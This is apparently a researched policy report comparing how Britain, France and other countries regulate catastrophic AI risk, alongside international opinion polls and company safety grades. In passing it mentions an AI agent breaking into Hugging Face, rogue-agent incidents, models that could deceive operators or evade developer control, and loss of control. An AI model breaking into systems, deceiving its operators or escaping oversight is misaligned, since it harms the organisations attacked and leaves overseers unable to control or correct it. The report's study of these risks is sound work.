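In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that its scientists studied the most serious emerging risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and the ways AI could undermine human control. They did not deal with freedom of speech or decide what counted as bias, he said.

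Kyle thus named loss of control as a risk, which Howard Lutnick did not do when he renamed the American institute four months later. In a letter to Parliament about the institute, Kyle also cited the first *International AI Safety Report* on how risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* had already put both safety and security within the institute's scope in 2023.

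The new name suited a government that wanted to talk about growth, and the rest of Kyle's message was less cautious. In Munich he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". That September, in *Peter Kyle’s Mansion House Speech 2025*, he described AI as the decisive competitive advantage of the century and said Britain must "think like the US" (Kyle, 2025).

### The law that Britain has not passed

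British governments have been promising a law on advanced AI since the institute began. A week after the Bletchley meeting, the Conservative science secretary, Michelle Donelan, told MPs that the government would eventually have to legislate but should not rush, according to The Independent's *Government not rushing into new AI laws, says Science Secretary*. Part of her argument was that a law would take about a year, while the next models would arrive within six months, so a voluntary testing agreement would protect people sooner.

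Labour went further in its 2024 election manifesto, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). In January 2025 the new Labour government said it would shortly consult on its proposals and give the institute a basis in law, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

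Ministers first planned a short bill that would have required companies to submit their models to the institute for testing. They postponed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment, according to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*. Kyle then planned a broader bill that would also deal with copyright. The evidence that ministers wanted to stay in line with Trump comes largely from anonymous Labour sources who spoke to *The Guardian*, and *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) repeats that newspaper's account. But Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who heads the parliamentary technology committee, had also asked the science minister whether this was the reason for the delay.

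Adding copyright to the bill made it harder to pass. Only a few companies would have objected to compulsory testing, whereas copyright set the whole AI industry against musicians, writers and publishers. By September 2026 the government had still not produced an AI bill, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

So developers can refuse to let the institute see a model. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* pointed out that the institute has no statutory power and that no British regulator can test an AI system before release or stop the release of a dangerous one. The committee, which includes members of both houses of Parliament, asked for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation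 Of AI* (2026) reports that the committee included the development of very powerful AI, such as artificial superintelligence, among the things that might be prohibited.

The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, has also introduced a bill to ban superintelligent systems. It has no government support, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

That same month the government rejected a proposal for a "kill switch", a last-resort emergency power to shut down a malfunctioning AI model. A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model at home would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). This objection is fair when a model runs on foreign servers, but weaker when it runs in a British data centre, because the state could order the centre to disconnect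 it.

UK ministers have accepted one small legal change. On 19 October they proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would help them learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The detailed rules will follow consultation with industry.

### Burnham's warning and the Manchester Compact

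Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in. At the United Nations in September, he said governments must heed warnings from inside the industry about an existential risk to humanity. His officials told AI companies that they expected full visibility of new models and threatened to legislate if they did not get it, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

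Burnham gave his clearest warning on 30 November, in evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He said the world was approaching a "tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction, in ways that people might not understand or be able to control. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says Burnham had asked the institute to publish its letter briefing him on these risks.

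The institute's experts told Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but the experts were highly uncertain. They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham was therefore repeating his own government's technical advice, including its uncertainty, so his warning is better evidence of official concern than a speechwriter's phrase would be.

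He proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. It would have four parts:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

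The first part is about loss of control, but Burnham has not said how dangerous a model would have to be before a government stopped it, or what would happen to a country that broke the agreement. The institute is to publish proposed technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these may supply some of the missing detail.

Leaders would not agree the compact until a summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham himself told MPs that the world could not wait that long to act. The United States also belongs to the G20, and Trump had already told the United Nations that his country "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme to control AI.

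At home, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models, but he did not announce any requirement to accept it.

### Does testing without legal powers show high concern?

Britain's spending shows that it takes catastrophic AI risk seriously, because governments rarely pay more than 100 technical specialists to study a danger they think is imaginary. Early testing by Britain's AI Security Institute can also reduce risk without a law, because developers may fix the weaknesses it finds, and ministers learn about new abilities before the public does.

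But the institute's findings protect people only if someone acts on them, and the institute itself cannot stop a release. If it found that a model could evade its developer's control and the developer released the model anyway, ministers could complain in public or try to pass emergency legislation. The arrangement works best with cooperative companies and less well with reckless ones, which are the most likely to need stopping.

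The institute's special access to American models may discourage ministers from seeking legal powers. In September, Finland and Norway launched a declaration that asked for compulsory testing before release and for UN members to explore a new international institution, but Britain did not sign it. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, said the institute's access was partly why the government wanted to stay "in lock step" with Washington, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. Jones wanted Britain to sign and thought it could still negotiate with the Americans about how to apply the declaration.

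If Jones is right, British policy understates the government's concern. Ministers depend on foreign companies for the information they need, and they may fear that a law would lead those companies to withdraw access without making any model safer. American companies could keep their newest models out of Britain and still develop them in California. The government could therefore be very worried and still prefer testing agreements and diplomacy. The increase in the institute's budget and the money for rogue-agent incidents fit this explanation.

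There is also a good case that the government is less worried than it sounds. Labour had a manifesto promise, a large majority and a short bill planned, but put investment and relations with Trump ahead of it. Burnham's proposals put most of the burden on other countries and on companies. Most of the new money goes to research, cyber defence and British technology, which ministers can justify on economic grounds. The planned biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in credits for using models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies Britain would need to regulate.

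The first case explains more of what happened in 2026, because the warnings became more specific while the budget grew. But it does not justify the lack of any legal right to inspect a model. A bill limited to that right would place very little burden on companies that already cooperate, so if the government continues to refuse to introduce one, that would be strong evidence that it puts good relations with Washington ahead of addressing the danger Burnham described.

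### France's fight over the EU AI Act

France opposed binding rules for general-purpose AI models in 2023, when EU negotiators were finishing the AI Act. The European Parliament wanted the act to cover the models behind products such as ChatGPT, as well as particular uses of AI. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper proposing that, instead of binding rules, developers follow codes of conduct and publish basic information about each model, with no penalties at first. Earlier that month, the French government had signed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from frontier AI.

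Mistral was only a few months old but had unusually good access to the government. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised the company and owned shares in it. Arthur Mensch, its chief executive, argued that the law should regulate products made with AI, not the underlying models. That position suited Mistral, which published model weights for others to build on. There was also a serious argument for it, since the same model can write poems or help run a hospital, and the risk depends partly on the use.

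The argument works less well for catastrophic risk. Product rules will not cover a person who downloads a model to plan a biological attack, and a model that deceives its operators may do so in any application. Someone has to check the model itself, and its developer is best placed to do that.

France lost the main argument but won concessions. The December 2023 agreement put light duties on most general-purpose models and stricter ones on the most powerful. It also exempted many open-source models from some of the lighter duties. Days later, President Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented, and France did not accept the text until February 2024.

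In this case, Mistral and the French government both put Mistral's growth ahead of binding checks on powerful models. The record does not show that Mistral decided French policy. Macron already wanted a European competitor to the American labs, and Germany had its own AI company to protect.

### What the Act requires of the most powerful models

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm, if the model's training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate less heavily trained models. Developers of these models must:

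- test them, including by trying to make them behave dangerously
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the Commission without undue delay
- protect the models against theft and other security breaches.

The Act states these duties in general terms. A code of practice from July 2025 gives more detail and names four risks to examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Companies can show that they comply by following the code or by other means. Early in July Mensch joined other European executives in asking for a two-year pause in the Act, but Mistral signed the code later that month.

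The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand information, evaluate a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

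The European Commission's powers under the AI Act apply to companies in France whatever the French government thinks of the risk. The Act is an EU regulation, so it needs no French law to take effect, and the Commission rather than a French regulator supervises general-purpose models. The French government can lobby in Brussels for weaker rules, but it cannot exempt Mistral from existing ones. American and Chinese developers face the same duties if they sell in the EU.

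The Act has gaps that matter for catastrophic risk. It excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes, and it generally does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market. It may therefore do little about a model that escapes during an early test. Even so, no British minister or American federal agency has comparable powers over a released model. Because these are EU rules, they are poor evidence of how worried the French government is.

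### French advice and INESIA

In March 2024 an official commission on AI advised the French government to invest about €5 billion a year for five years. The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chairs the board of a leading French university, led the commission. It warned against both excessive pessimism and excessive optimism, and gave much more attention to the danger of France falling behind than to extreme risks. The commission was expert, but it was not neutral about those risks. Its members included Mensch, Cédric O and Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist and one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI threatens human existence.

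France created its national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, in January 2025. INESIA coordinates existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory. The industry ministry oversees INESIA jointly with the office that coordinates defence and national security for the prime minister. With INESIA, France joined the countries that have AI safety institutes, but it did not create a large new laboratory like Britain's.

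Macron prioritised developing France's AI industry when he opened the Paris summit the following month. He announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, most of it private or foreign money, and promised to speed up permits for data centres as France had done when rebuilding Notre-Dame, according to Swissinfo's *Macron pede “reação” europeia na cúpula sobre IA de Paris*.

### Macron's change of tone in 2026

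By November 2026 Macron had written of "real risks" to collective security, in a post quoted in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). On 9 November he convened about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers, in person and by video, to continue talks begun at the G7 meeting in Évian that June. The meeting ended with a declaration known as the Paris Call. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, along with companies including Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

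The signatories want a common way to evaluate frontier models, particularly for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers also promised to create ways to interrupt their models, and governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). These commitments differ greatly from France's position in 2023, when its government opposed binding rules on the models themselves. But the French presidency gave no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) pointed out.

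In a newspaper interview around the same time, Macron said that France and its partners were creating "the start" of frontier AI regulation. He grouped the dangers into harm to children, threats to democracy and threats to national security. Most of the interview, as described in Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026), was about children. He said that developers would accept independent checks before children used their models, and he was prepared to ban harmful uses. These safety measures are not aimed at catastrophic risk.

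### How worried is France?

There is a case that France is more worried than its policy shows. A French government that feared frontier models would still have little reason to pass its own law, because the EU's AI Act already covers them and the European Commission can enforce it. INESIA's link to the national security office suggests that officials are concerned about more than product quality. Macron also endorsed a text on loss of control that places expectations on Mistral, which his government had protected three years earlier.

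The opposing argument is that France has supported safety mostly when doing so required little of it. It resisted binding rules when they threatened Mistral, and its support in 2026 came mainly through voluntary promises. France also did not sign the Finnish and Norwegian declaration in September, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Signing should have been easy for a country whose developers already have testing duties under EU law. France may have objected to the proposed international institution or preferred to promote its own declaration, but neither explanation suggests much urgency.

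France's conduct up to 2025 better fits the reading that it is less worried. Macron's language has changed since then, and so have the events he is responding to, but France has yet to accept a burden that the Act did not already impose. A Commission order against a Mistral model would be a better test. If the French government backed the order, it would put safety ahead of its most important AI company for the first time.

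### South Korea, the Emirates, Canada, Japan and Israel

These governments host no lab close to the frontier, so they have less to lose from strict rules on the most powerful models and are less able to enforce those rules against foreign developers. The table gives one sign of concern for each country and one reason to doubt it.

| Country | Evidence of concern | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
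| South Korea | A law in force since January 2026 makes developers assess and reduce the risks of models trained with at least 10^26 operations | The highest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government suspended fines for at least the first year |
| United Arab Emirates | The state-linked company G42 has a safety framework with limits for biological and cyber abilities | The framework belongs to one company, which can change it |
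| Canada | It signed both the September declaration and the Paris Call | Its main AI bill died in January 2025 when the government suspended Parliament |
| Japan | It has had an AI safety institute since February 2024 | Its 2025 AI law promotes development and has no penalties for companies |
| Israel | It signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 | Its national policy favours voluntary standards and separate rules for each industry |

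South Korea is the only one of the five with binding duties aimed at the most powerful models. Developers' duties include monitoring for safety incidents and reporting to the government on what they have done. But the law's threshold for coverage is ten times higher than the EU's, and the fine would be negligible for a company able to train such a model. Korean officials take the risk seriously enough to legislate, but they have not shown that they would confront a large developer over it.

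G42 is hard to separate from the Emirati government. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser, so the company's safety framework is better evidence of official attitudes than a private firm's would usually be. The foreign minister signed the September declaration, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). But the state is investing heavily in data centres and wants to become a major AI power, which gives it a strong reason to avoid rules that would slow G42 down.

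Canada has the clearest record of stated concern. It opened a safety institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, works in Montreal. But in 2025 its first AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefits. The two documents Prime Minister Mark Carney signed in autumn 2026 suggest a renewed emphasis on safety, though neither binds Canada.

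Japan and Israel signed neither document at its launch. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, joined the Paris meeting and asked for closer cooperation on assessing risks, but said that countries could supervise models in different ways. The Japanese company Sakana AI signed the Paris Call. Israel's absence is harder to interpret. It has no frontier lab to supervise and its security agencies work largely in secret, so its government might say little in public whatever it believed.

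## Do the public and researchers worry more in some countries?

People in the United States, Canada and Britain tend to be more negative about AI than people in other host countries. Chinese respondents are among the least worried in the two large polls below that include them. But most international polls measure general unease about AI, often over jobs or false information. French respondents are as worried as Americans and Britons about the narrower question of a threat to humanity, and the average Chinese respondent also leans towards agreeing that this danger exists. A country's level of public worry is a poor guide to what its government has done.

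### General unease

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, including every host except China and the United Arab Emirates. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, nearly all by phone or face to face, and 5,023 Americans that June. It asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally.

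About half of Americans were mainly concerned, one of the highest shares in the survey. South Korea had the lowest, at 16%, and the median country had 34%. Concern outweighed excitement everywhere except South Korea and Israel, according to Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI?*

Pew's question does not distinguish fear of catastrophe from other worries about AI. A parent who thinks chatbots are bad for homework and an engineer who expects human extinction would both choose "more concerned than excited".

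The British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a report published in June 2026. The sample included the United States, Britain, France, Canada and Japan, but not China. Zhang and Johnson report in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third of respondents put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, followed by the French, the British and the Germans.

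Public First's results bear more directly on catastrophic risk than Pew's. The most common fears included loss of human control over advanced AI, misuse by bad actors and job losses, and many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control". But Dahlkamp (2026) reported in *People around the world see a winner on AI* that the leading worries in the United States were misinformation, deepfakes and jobs. So although Americans have some of the most negative views of AI, they are not necessarily the most afraid of losing control of it.

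American opinion has also changed quickly. In 2024, 39% of Americans told Public First that AI would make society better and 34% said it would make society worse. By 2026, 31% said better and 40% said worse. British opinion has moved in the same direction. The share of Britons who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026). Some 62% of Britons said these products made them nervous, compared with an average of 50% across 32 countries.

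YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* describes a similar divide within the West. It covered nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Canada and France, but none in Asia.

GlobeScan, a polling company, did include China. It surveyed 31,960 people online in 33 countries and territories in July and August 2025, and published its results for Generation Z, the youngest adults, in 2026. Respondents rated a list of possible global problems, one of which was "the dangers of artificial intelligence", on a four-point scale from "very serious" to "not at all serious". In GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment*, the shares of young people who chose "very serious" in the host countries were:

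| Country | "Very serious" |
|---|---|
| United States | 40% |
| Britain | 30% |
| Canada | 27% |
| South Korea | 21% |
| France | 18% |
| China | 13% |
| Japan | 12% |

Sampling error may explain the smaller gaps, but the gap between young Americans and young Chinese is too large for that. GlobeScan interviewed an average of about 970 people of all ages in each place, so each national figure for Generation Z comes from a much smaller group. Respondents also had to decide for themselves which dangers the question covered. GlobeScan interprets the results mainly in terms of jobs and economic prospects.

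### Questions about a threat to humanity

The best direct comparison of the four largest hosts comes from a survey about military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) used an Ipsos online panel to survey 1,000 adults in each of nine countries between 28 January and 2 March 2026. It also asked respondents about AI in general, having them rate several statements about its risks and benefits from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

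| Statement | France | Britain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity" | 5.65 | 5.60 | 5.59 | 4.89 |
| "As AI increasingly takes over decision-making, we risk losing control over our lives" | 5.31 | 5.34 | 5.27 | 4.20 |
| "AI is likely to cause widespread job displacement and unemployment" | 5.47 | 5.36 | 5.23 | 4.67 |
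| "AI will help humanity to address existential threats more successfully" | 4.12 | 4.24 | 4.44 | 5.14 |

France, Britain and the United States are effectively tied on the existential threat, because they differ by only a few hundredths of a point, well within the margin of error. France's position is surprising because few young French people told GlobeScan that AI's dangers were very serious, yet French adults agreed as strongly as anyone that unchecked AI could threaten humanity. Both results may be right, since the polls differ in age group, date and question, but they show that a country's place in one ranking reveals little about its place in another.

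China's average is about 0.7 points lower than those of the other three, but still above the midpoint. Italy, also among the nine, scored lower, at 4.85. Chinese respondents stand out more on losing control, where their average was the lowest and close to neutral. They were also much more hopeful that AI would help humanity deal with existential threats. So the Chinese public seems to accept that AI could be dangerous while expecting more good from it.

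Neither risk statement matches catastrophic AI risk exactly. "Losing control over our lives" could describe a bank's software refusing a loan as well as an AI system that resists shutdown. The word "unchecked" makes the existential statement easier to accept, because someone who trusts the government to keep AI in check can agree with it without being worried. This may matter more in China, where respondents rated the trustworthiness of their own country's international conduct at 6.17 out of 7, than in the United States, where respondents rated it at 4.64.

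### Naming a risk and choosing it from a list

The number of people who fear extinction from AI depends heavily on whether the pollster mentions AI. For *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) surveyed 1,452 British adults online in the summer of 2024. Without suggesting any answers, they asked for three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". They sorted the answers into categories with a language model and checked its work by hand.

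Only 9% of Britons named AI, after the results were adjusted to match the population. More named climate change (58%), nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%), and asteroids and other cosmic events (25%). When YouGov gave Britons a list of possible causes in 2023 and let them choose up to three, about 17% picked AI.

The difference is probably greater than it looks. Rethink Priorities, the research group behind the 2024 survey, points out that nearly all its respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's seem to have chosen about two on average. That should have lowered every percentage in YouGov's poll, as it did for climate change, which fell to 38%, but the percentage for AI rose. People may find the idea plausible only once someone suggests it, or they may already believe it but worry about looking silly.

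The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, asked the same open question in other countries, and about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI. The American result is close to the British one, and few people in either country name AI as a cause of extinction without prompting.

Questions about a single danger produce much higher figures. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States, Britain and France. Respondents ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, but around 60% of people in this and various other polls said they were concerned when asked about losing control of AI. In a separate test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, existential risk was the least effective theme, while jobs and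 children worked best.

A politician could accurately cite either 9% or 60% as the share of the public that worries about AI catastrophe. The 9% are people who name the danger in answer to an open question, and the 60% are people who agree that it is worrying when a question mentions it. Comparing an open question in one country with a prompted question in another would make the two countries look different even if their publics worried equally.

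### Students at two elite Chinese universities

For *Survey*, a Jamestown Foundation article, Corvino and Li (2024) asked Chinese students directly about extinction. In April 2024 they collected 1,028 responses, about half each from Tsinghua University and Peking University, through online forums open only to current students. Many graduates of these universities go on to influential jobs, so the students' views may matter more to future policy than a typical citizen's.

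The students ranked AI that pursues the wrong goals last among the possible causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. 17% agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 64% disagreed. Four-fifths thought AI would do more good than harm.

But 85% agreed that "AI should be regulated by the Chinese government", and only 6% disagreed. About 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Fewer people supported a worldwide six-month pause on large AI systems (35%) than opposed it (43%).

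People can have little fear of extinction from AI and still strongly support regulating it, because there are many other reasons to regulate AI. The students' most common first choice among AI risks was surveillance and loss of privacy, and existential risk came second. Extinction from AI therefore looks like a minor concern compared with other ways humanity might end, but a fairly important one compared with other AI risks.

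Corvino and Li conclude that the students were less worried about extinction than people in the United States and Europe, but the evidence is mixed. In a YouGov poll of 1,000 American adults, 44% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction, well above the students' 17%. But Americans also put AI last when Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question about the causes of extinction. Elite students may also differ from the general public in any country. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites two American polls that asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 70% of 1,001 voters agreed in 2023, but only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Comparing Chinese students with American adults therefore probably exaggerates the difference between the countries.

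An earlier Chinese poll, by Yi Zeng's Center for Long-term AI in Beijing, also found strong support for rules and much less for a pause. About 91% of respondents favoured compulsory ethics, safety and governance frameworks for large models used in social services. About 27% supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and about another 6% supported pausing all research into large models. In American polls from 2023 that Corvino and Li cite, between 51% and 61% of adults supported a pause.

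Two later surveys, GlobeScan's from the summer of 2025 and one by Jungherr and colleagues from early 2026, include people outside the universities. They confirm that Chinese respondents are less anxious than Americans, but the average of 4.89 on existential threats is hard to reconcile with the students' flat rejection of the idea. The later statement was about "unchecked" AI, which is easier to agree with, and AI had advanced a great deal in nearly two years. These surveys don't show how much of the difference is a real change of mind.

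### AI researchers and officials

Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI, then sorted the 3,718 open-ended answers by hand. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%), and a further 4.0% concerned alignment and control.

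Karanam takes this as a correction to media stories about doom. It is good evidence that most researchers worry most about something other than catastrophe, but it does not show that they think catastrophe is unlikely. A researcher who put the chance of extinction at one in twenty might still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Some answers about malicious use may also refer to biological weapons or large cyberattacks, since few respondents said what kind of misuse they meant.

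Karanam gives no breakdown by country, so the survey doesn't show whether American researchers worry more than Chinese ones. The share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and companies. In China, the Center for Long-term AI also surveyed students and scholars in AI-related fields. It found that 76% thought "strong AI", a term covering human-level AI and superintelligence, was achievable, though most did not expect it before 2050. This result doesn't measure worry, since people who think strong AI is achievable may either fear or welcome it.

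None of the surveys described here polled legislators or officials as a group, so the evidence about their attitudes still comes from their statements and their governments' conduct.

### Why the national figures may mislead

Online panels leave out people who do not use the internet and tend to underrepresent those who use it little. In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, Ipsos set quotas for age, gender and region, but not for urban and rural residents. That probably matters most in China, which has a large rural population. Pew's telephone and face-to-face interviews avoid much of this problem, but Pew did not survey China, the country where public opinion is hardest to measure.

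People in different countries may also use the same scale differently. Some avoid extreme answers, which would lower their score in a poll like GlobeScan's that reports only the share choosing "very serious". Others tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. Neither habit easily explains the Chinese results from early 2026. Chinese respondents gave strong answers to other questions, and their ratings of the existential threat were more spread out than the American ones. They also agreed more than Americans with statements about the benefits of AI and the value of international rules. If that reflects a general tendency to agree, the same tendency would have raised their worry score, and the true gap with the United States might be larger.

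Self-censorship could work in the opposite direction. The Chinese government promotes AI as a source of growth, so a cautious respondent may prefer to sound optimistic. Corvino and Li promised anonymity, but the students had to supply their WeChat IDs to be paid. On the two most political questions, regulation and cooperation with the United States, most students chose the position the Chinese government prefers. Their answers may still have been sincere, since American polls have also found majorities for regulating AI. Self-censorship seems less likely to explain why students ranked AI below natural disasters.

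Translation can change the meaning of a survey question. In the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, the English wording was that unchecked AI "could" threaten humanity, while the German wording was that it "will". Germans averaged 5.03, well below the French and British scores, and the stronger wording may account for some of the gap. The Chinese version used a word for "may", so stronger wording does not explain China's low score. Corvino and Li used the Chinese term for "frontier AI" because "transformative AI" has no natural Chinese equivalent.

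GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?* reviews earlier surveys, mainly from North America and Europe, and warns against applying its findings elsewhere. Pew and GlobeScan did their fieldwork in 2025, Jungherr and colleagues did theirs in early 2026, and Public First published its poll in June. All four polls came before an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, so they cannot show whether that incident frightened people more in some countries than in others.

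### Public worry and government action

No single poll covers all nine host countries, and the ranking of countries by worry differs between polls. The table therefore shows rough levels of public worry beside each government's main measures on catastrophic risk.

| Country | Public worry | Government action |
|---|---|---|
| United States | High in all the polls | Voluntary federal testing; binding laws in three states |
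| Canada | High in Public First's poll, moderate among the young | A safety institute, but no AI law |
| Britain | High | The largest testing institute, without legal powers |
| France | High on existential threats, low among the young | Binding EU rules that its government first resisted |
| South Korea | Lowest in Pew's survey | A binding law with small fines |
| China | Lower than in the United States, Britain and France | Detailed guidance; a compulsory standard for agents in preparation |
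| Japan | Low among the young | A safety institute and a law without penalties |
| Israel | Concern does not outweigh excitement | Voluntary standards |
| United Arab Emirates | Not in these polls | A state-linked company's own framework |

Public worry matches government caution in some countries but not in others. Britain has a very worried public and does the most government testing, while Israel has a relatively relaxed public and no binding rules. But South Korea has a national law on the most powerful models although its people were the least concerned in Pew's survey, and the United States has no such federal law although Americans are among the most worried. French, British and American adults gave almost identical answers about existential threats, but the three countries have very different rules.

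Britain would rank first among governments by spending on tests, while France would rank first by binding duties. A ranking of countries by public worry could therefore match one of these rankings and contradict the other.

How much people worry about AI also doesn't show whether they want the government to slow it down. The Tsinghua and Peking University students were calm about extinction but overwhelmingly favoured regulation. Americans are uneasy about AI, but Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults that June, found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in developing it, and only 22% thought it of little or no importance. In 2025, 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not, while 72% of Israelis trusted theirs. Where few people trust the regulator,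 a high level of worry may reflect distrust of the government as well as concern about the technology.

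## Do AI companies take more precautions in some countries?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish more about their precautions against catastrophe than any leading Chinese or French company. But country explains only part of the difference. In the most detailed comparison, xAI, which is also American, scores below two Chinese companies, and France's Mistral comes last despite being subject to the EU's binding rules. The comparisons depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, and Chinese companies publish little.

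### What outsiders can compare

Outsiders rarely see a company's safety work directly, so they rely on public evidence. The easiest evidence to check is whether the company has published a frontier safety framework. A useful framework sets a threshold for each dangerous ability and commits the company to a response when a model reaches it, such as tighter security or a delayed release.

Companies can also test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. A model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to, so careful testers use a version without the usual refusals and give it the tools an attacker would have. In a human uplift trial, they compare how well people do a risky task with and without the model's help. Outsiders learn from these tests only if the company publishes the results and names the model, preferably by the day of release.

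Outside evaluators can check a company's own results, but they often depend on the company for access and sometimes for payment. Incident reports show what a company does when its precautions fail. A company may do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, it might test thoroughly but publish nothing, or publish a long framework that never affects a release.

### The AI Safety Index

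The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the broadest comparison, the *AI Safety Index*, in July 2026. The index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute's staff gathered public documents, benchmark results and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey.

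The graders were seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, whose team produced the *Global Index for AI Safety*. Each graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
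|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Britain, American-owned | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | United States | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | F |
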